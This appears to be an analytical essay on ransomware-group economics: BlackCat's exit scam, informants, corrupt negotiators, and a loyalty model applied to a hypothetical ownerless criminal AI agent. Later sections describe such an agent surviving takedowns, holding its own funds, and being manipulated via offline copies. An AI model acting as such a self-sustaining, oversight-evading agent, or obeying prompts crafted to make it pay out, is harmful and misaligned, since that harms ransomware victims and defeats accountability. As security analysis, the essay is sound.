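On 1 March 2024, about $22 million arrived at a cryptocurrency address that researchers had already linked to the ransomware programme BlackCat. Two days later, an affiliate called Notchy wrote on the forum RAMP that the money was Change Healthcare's ransom and that BlackCat had suspended his account and kept his share. According to Krebs on Security (2024), BlackCat's affiliates earned 60 to 90% of each ransom, so his share was between $13.2 million and $19.8 million.

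BlackCat's representative did not offer to pay Notchy, and wrote that the group was closing because of "the feds" and had found a buyer for its source code. An FBI seizure notice appeared on BlackCat's site, but Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft examined the page's code and concluded that the site had not been seized. Other researchers thought somebody had copied the notice from the FBI's operation in December. According to CyberScoop's *ALPHV steps up laundering of Change Healthcare ransom payments*, BlackCat then laundered the money and Notchy went quiet. Notchy claimed he still had four terabytes of stolen data, so he could have tried to make up his loss by extorting the same victim again.

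About two weeks before the exit scam, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information identifying or locating BlackCat's leaders. It also offered up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone conspiring to take part in BlackCat attacks (Dissent, 2024, *Reward for Information*). Pigott (2025), in *Reward Offers Of Up To $11 Million*, later announced rewards for information on leaders of three older kinds of ransomware and promised to keep informants' identities confidential.

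BlackCat gave an FBI informant access to its affiliate panel, according to an affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023). The informant had replied to an advert for affiliates on a public forum and satisfactorily answered questions about breaking into networks. The FBI later collected the private keys to 946 BlackCat sites, including that panel. The affidavit does not explain how, so it is unclear whether the informant's access helped.

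BlackCat's attackers also paid Angelo Martino, who negotiated with ransomware groups for a company that victims hired. From April 2023 he sold the attackers confidential details of five clients' negotiating positions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The five clients paid $75.25 million in ransoms, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*.

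Martino and two other security professionals, Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg, also became BlackCat affiliates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes a ransom of about $1.2 million, of which they kept 80%, or about $320,000 each. Investigators have seized $10 million in assets from Martino, so he probably earned far more by betraying his clients than by attacking companies himself. In 2026 he was sentenced to 70 months in prison, and the other two to four years each.

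Criminals have also attacked rival services and exposed those services' customers. In spring 2026 a group called 0APT leaked the records of KryBit, a new ransomware group with two administrators and five affiliates. KryBit hacked 0APT in return and published logs showing that 0APT had invented all 190-plus victims on its leak site, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Turf War as 0APT and KryBit Groups Trade Blows*. A rival may also have hacked LockBit's panel in 2025. The same people may have hacked the Everest ransomware group a month earlier, but nobody has claimed responsibility (CPO Magazine, 2025).

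The Gentlemen, one of the busiest ransomware programmes of 2026, lost its internal chats in May after someone broke into the company hosting its servers. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) reports that a forum user offered the data for $10,000 and gave it away three days later. The group was already worried about insiders. In February its administrator, zeta88, wrote that if there were "rats" on board again, the group would change its Tor address and delete the rat.

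### What loyalty is worth

Suppose a customer gains *v* dollars a month from a service, after paying for it, and the service has a chance *d* of surviving from one month to the next. He gains *v* this month, expects *dv* next month and *d*²*v* the month after. If he stays loyal, he can expect a total of

*v* + *dv* + *d*²*v* + … = *v* / (1 − *d*)

A gain of $5,000 a month is plausible for a small-time extortionist. FunkSec, a group of inexperienced criminals who used AI to help write their ransomware, demanded about $10,000 on average, according to ZeroFox, so one payment of that size every two months would bring in $5,000 a month. At that rate, with *d* at 0.9, loyalty is worth $50,000. A customer who cared only about money would betray the service for a guaranteed reward of $200,000, or steal that much from it.

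| Monthly chance of survival | Average life | Value of loyalty at $5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 months | $25,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 months | $50,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 months | $100,000 |
| 0.975 | 40 months | $200,000 |

The same model helps to explain BlackCat's exit scam. Victims had paid "hundreds of millions" of dollars over the programme's first two years. If the total was $200 million, they paid about $8.3 million a month. BlackCat offered affiliates 90% after the FBI's operation, which would have left its administrators about $830,000 a month. Notchy's share at that rate was $19.8 million, or about two years of their commission. Paying him would have been more profitable than keeping his share only if they expected the programme to last about two more years, and the FBI had been in their systems less than three months earlier. If victims had paid twice as much, the administrators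 would have needed to expect only one more year.

The model makes several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- **The reward is certain.** Governments offer "up to" a sum and usually want an arrest or a conviction. A $200,000 reward with a one-in-four chance of payment is worth the same as loyalty. For a $10 million reward, a chance of one in 200 would be enough.
- **The customer has nowhere else to go.** If a rival service would earn him $4,500 a month, staying loyal gains him only $500 a month, or $5,000 in total. LockBit's affiliates changed programmes easily, so loyalty may often be worth this little.
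- **Betrayal costs him nothing.** Evidence against the service may also incriminate him, and his partners may take revenge. A 15% chance of losing something he values at $1 million would cancel out the advantage of a $200,000 reward.

### A hundred customers

A service's survival depends on all its customers. If each of 100 customers independently has a 1% chance of betraying it in a given month, the chance of at least one betrayal that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the 60 customers the agent needs to break even, it is still about 45%.

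At these odds, a service with 100 customers can have a 90% chance of surviving each month only if no more than about one betrayal in ten is fatal. If every betrayal were fatal, the service would have at most a 37% chance of lasting another month, and loyalty to it would be worth about $7,900 instead of $50,000. Customers who expected others to betray the service would have less reason to be loyal themselves.

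Lumma's history suggests that fatal betrayals are much rarer than this. Its developer claimed about 400 customers in November 2023, and the service ran for another 18 months before Microsoft and police seized its domains. If each customer had had a 1% monthly chance of bringing it down, it would have had a 2% chance of lasting one month. An even chance of lasting 18 months would require a monthly rate of about 0.01% per customer. Lumma was unusually successful, so the typical rate may be higher. But most of its customers probably knew only a login page and a support contact, so they could not have done it much damage.

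Customers don't decide independently either. A new reward, or an update that exposed them to police, could tempt many of them at once. If the average rate of betrayal stayed the same, fewer months would have a betrayal, but several customers might betray the service in the same month. The calculation also leaves out people who join in order to betray the service. BlackCat's informant was already working with the FBI when he applied, so good service would not have kept him loyal.

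### Paying to keep the agent running

Customers would unintentionally keep an ownerless agent running if it was cheaper or better than its rivals. It could be cheaper because no owner takes a profit. With 100 customers and the costs already assumed, the agent would break even by charging each about $30 a month, compared with the $50 in the budget. But at that price it would have no savings to pay for restarting after a takedown.

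The Gentlemen's chats show how experienced criminals compare services. zeta88 named DragonForce as one of only two ransomware programmes he would choose from a list, because it paid the people who worked with it. He had heard complaints only about its software, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). He was also interested in the percentage another programme took. This suggests customers might prefer an agent that reliably paid them to a more capable one that had cheated somebody.

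An agent that handled ransoms would have a strong incentive to cheat. BlackCat's $22 million would cover the agent's running costs of $2,540 a month for more than 700 years. If its only aim was to keep running, it would gain more from one large theft than from decades of honest service, and it could start again under another name. Customers could protect themselves by paying monthly and by collecting ransoms themselves before sending the agent its share, as LockBit's affiliates did.

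Readers commenting on the Krebs on Security article discussed another safeguard, a blockchain contract that would split each ransom automatically. One objected that a dishonest operator could give the victim a different address. An agent conducting the negotiation could do the same.

A single customer might also rescue an agent that was running out of money. Someone who gained $5,000 a month from it could pay all its costs for a month and still profit. A customer who paid $50 for something worth $60 to him could not, and would hope that somebody else stepped in. The few who earned the most from the agent would therefore be the most likely to save it, and they might want control of it in return.

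### Taking control

A customer who provided the agent's server could read its files, copy them or switch it off. Tor would not prevent this. The Gentlemen ran their chat system on a hidden Tor address but still lost the messages when someone broke into their host.

A customer could also take the agent's keys. According to the FBI's affidavit, anyone who has the private key to a Tor site can send its visitors to a different server, so the customer could replace the agent with his own software at the same address.

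How the agent holds its money also matters, especially if it has copied itself. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy could have its own wallet, so a thief who got one key could take only that copy's money. All copies could share a wallet with the developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could keep a private wallet and send part of its surplus to a shared one. A customer who got the key to the shared wallet would gain the developer's power over all the copies in the second arrangement, but in the third would get only the surplus they had sent.

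Several customers could instead share control through multisig payments like those Hansa offered. If each payment needed approval from any three of five customers, no single customer could empty the wallet. However, three could still do so together, and an informant among the five would learn who else to report.

Copying the agent would be less disruptive. Its instructions and tools are files, so a customer who got hold of them could run his own version and leave the original alone. The copy would lack the agent's reputation, but he could charge less for its services. If the copy took more than 40 of the agent's 100 customers, the original would start to lose money.

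A customer who takes control of an ownerless agent becomes its owner. Police could arrest him, and his partners could inform on him. He would have a reason to hide his control, and the other customers might keep paying for what they believed was an independent service.

### Betraying the agent, and being betrayed by it

A small agent with three months' costs in reserve would hold about $7,600, far less than the $50,000 a customer would gain by staying loyal in the example. If the agent collected ransoms on its customers' behalf, a single median payment of $59,565 would be enough to make stealing from it more profitable than loyalty. The agent could protect itself by keeping its balance low, but then it would have less money for recovering from a takedown.

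A customer would find it hard to claim an existing reward for informing on an ownerless agent. These rewards are for information about people, so the customer could collect only by informing on the person who launched the agent or on another customer. A reward aimed at the agent itself would have to pay for information about its servers, keys or money. Qu and colleagues suggest giving courts power over such agents' funds, possibly by treating the agent as a limited legal entity that courts could fine. Under their proposal, people who help deploy the agent or benefit from it would remain legally responsible.

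Arrested customers would have a different reason to inform on the provider. Someone facing several years in prison may value a shorter sentence, which ANOM's source was hoping for, more than anything they would gain by staying loyal. Rivals have no reason to be loyal, because they earn nothing from the service and might win its customers if it failed.

The agent could betray its customers too. In the budget, each customer brings in $42.50 a month after the cost of cashing out, so if the business has a 90% chance of surviving each month, a customer is worth $425 to the agent. The whole business has a surplus of $1,710 a month and is worth $17,100. An agent that cared only about money would sell its customer list for any price above that, even if the sale ended the business. The FBI paid ANOM's source about seven times that amount. The agent's builder could instruct it never to sell its customers'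 details, but the customers could not check the instructions.

### Why not run your own agent?

A criminal who can run an open-weight agent has little reason to pay for an ownerless one. In the budget, 100 customers share one GPU, so each gets an average of 7.2 hours of GPU time a month, which anyone could rent directly for $10.80. Matching the service would cost somewhat more, because a GPU can answer several customers at once, but the customer is still paying mostly for something other than computing power.

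Part of the $39.20 difference pays for skill. If a criminal needed 20 hours to set up his own agent and valued his time at $50 an hour, he would need more than two years to recover the cost. If free tools cut the work to one hour, he would need less than two months. Attackers already use free agent platforms such as Cairn, so the provider's advantage may not last.

The Gentlemen's chats contain evidence on both sides. zeta88 built the group's control panel in three days with an AI's help, and another member recommended a version of the open-weight model Qwen with its restrictions removed. But when the group discussed running its own model to sort stolen data, a member called Protagor wrote, "I have no idea how to do that". Check Point Research found no sign that the group carried out the plan, though Ransom-ISAC's timeline records that the group rented a GPU for data analysis in April 2026.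 If the timeline is right, the group learned enough to try within the six months the leaked chats cover.

ZeroFox expects a new method to spread from its first user to most affiliates in about 12 to 18 months. If JADEPUFFER was the starting point, attack agents would be in widespread use between the middle and end of 2027. ZeroFox also thinks that affiliates usually handle only one or two stages of an attack well and depend on instructions or colleagues for the rest. Such affiliates are the most likely customers for a rented agent, but they may also earn the least from it.

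A large provider would also benefit from scale. It would see many negotiations and could learn which demands victims pay. It could also build a track record of restoring victims' files, while a criminal with his own new agent would start without one. But a service with a human owner could offer the same skill and scale, so these advantages explain why someone would rent an agent but not why he would choose one without an owner.

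An ownerless agent might also give customers someone else to blame. Criminals already use blame against their victims. The Gentlemen used data stolen from a British consultancy to attack a company in Turkey, then planned to publicly name the consultancy as their source of access, partly so that the Turkish company would sue it. A customer whose rented agent attacked a hospital could claim that the agent had chosen the target. This might help him with forum administrators, but probably not in court if he paid for an attack and knew what he was buying. He could also make the same claim about an agent he owned.

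Customers seem more likely to choose an ownerless agent for a lower price than for its lack of an owner, because they can check the price but not whether the agent really has no owner. A service with an owner could still charge less by using stolen computing power.

### An AI provider compared with a human one

| | Human provider | Ownerless AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Police can jail him if he is within reach | Police can only seize or shut down its servers and money |
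| Questioning | He can refuse, lie or make a deal | It cannot testify, but police can search its records and question a copy |
| Copying | A thief gets his files but not his experience | A thief may get a complete working version |
| Imitation | Old partners may notice a change | A copy with the same keys may be indistinguishable |
| Manipulation | He may become suspicious and stop replying | An attacker can practise on a copy first |

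Police can question an agent in ways they cannot question a person, and this matters to customers. Martino's partners had to worry that he might give evidence against them, though he could have refused. Once police have an agent's server, the agent no longer has that choice, because they could ask a copy the same question in thousands of ways and check its answers against the logs.

A dishonest customer could use a copy in a similar way. Suppose one message in 1,000 would persuade the agent to send him money. Trying messages on the live agent would take a long time and might get his account closed. With a copy on his own machine, he could try 1,000 in an evening and send the live agent only the one that worked. If the agent ran on a well-known open-weight model, he could practise on that without stealing anything, though his results would be less reliable without the agent's instructions.

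The agent's builder could reduce this risk with an ordinary program that blocked payments above a total of, say, $500 a day, regardless of the model's output. But the builder would have to choose the limit before giving up control. If the agent could change the limit, a customer might persuade it to do so, but a fixed limit might prevent it from paying for new servers quickly enough after a takedown.
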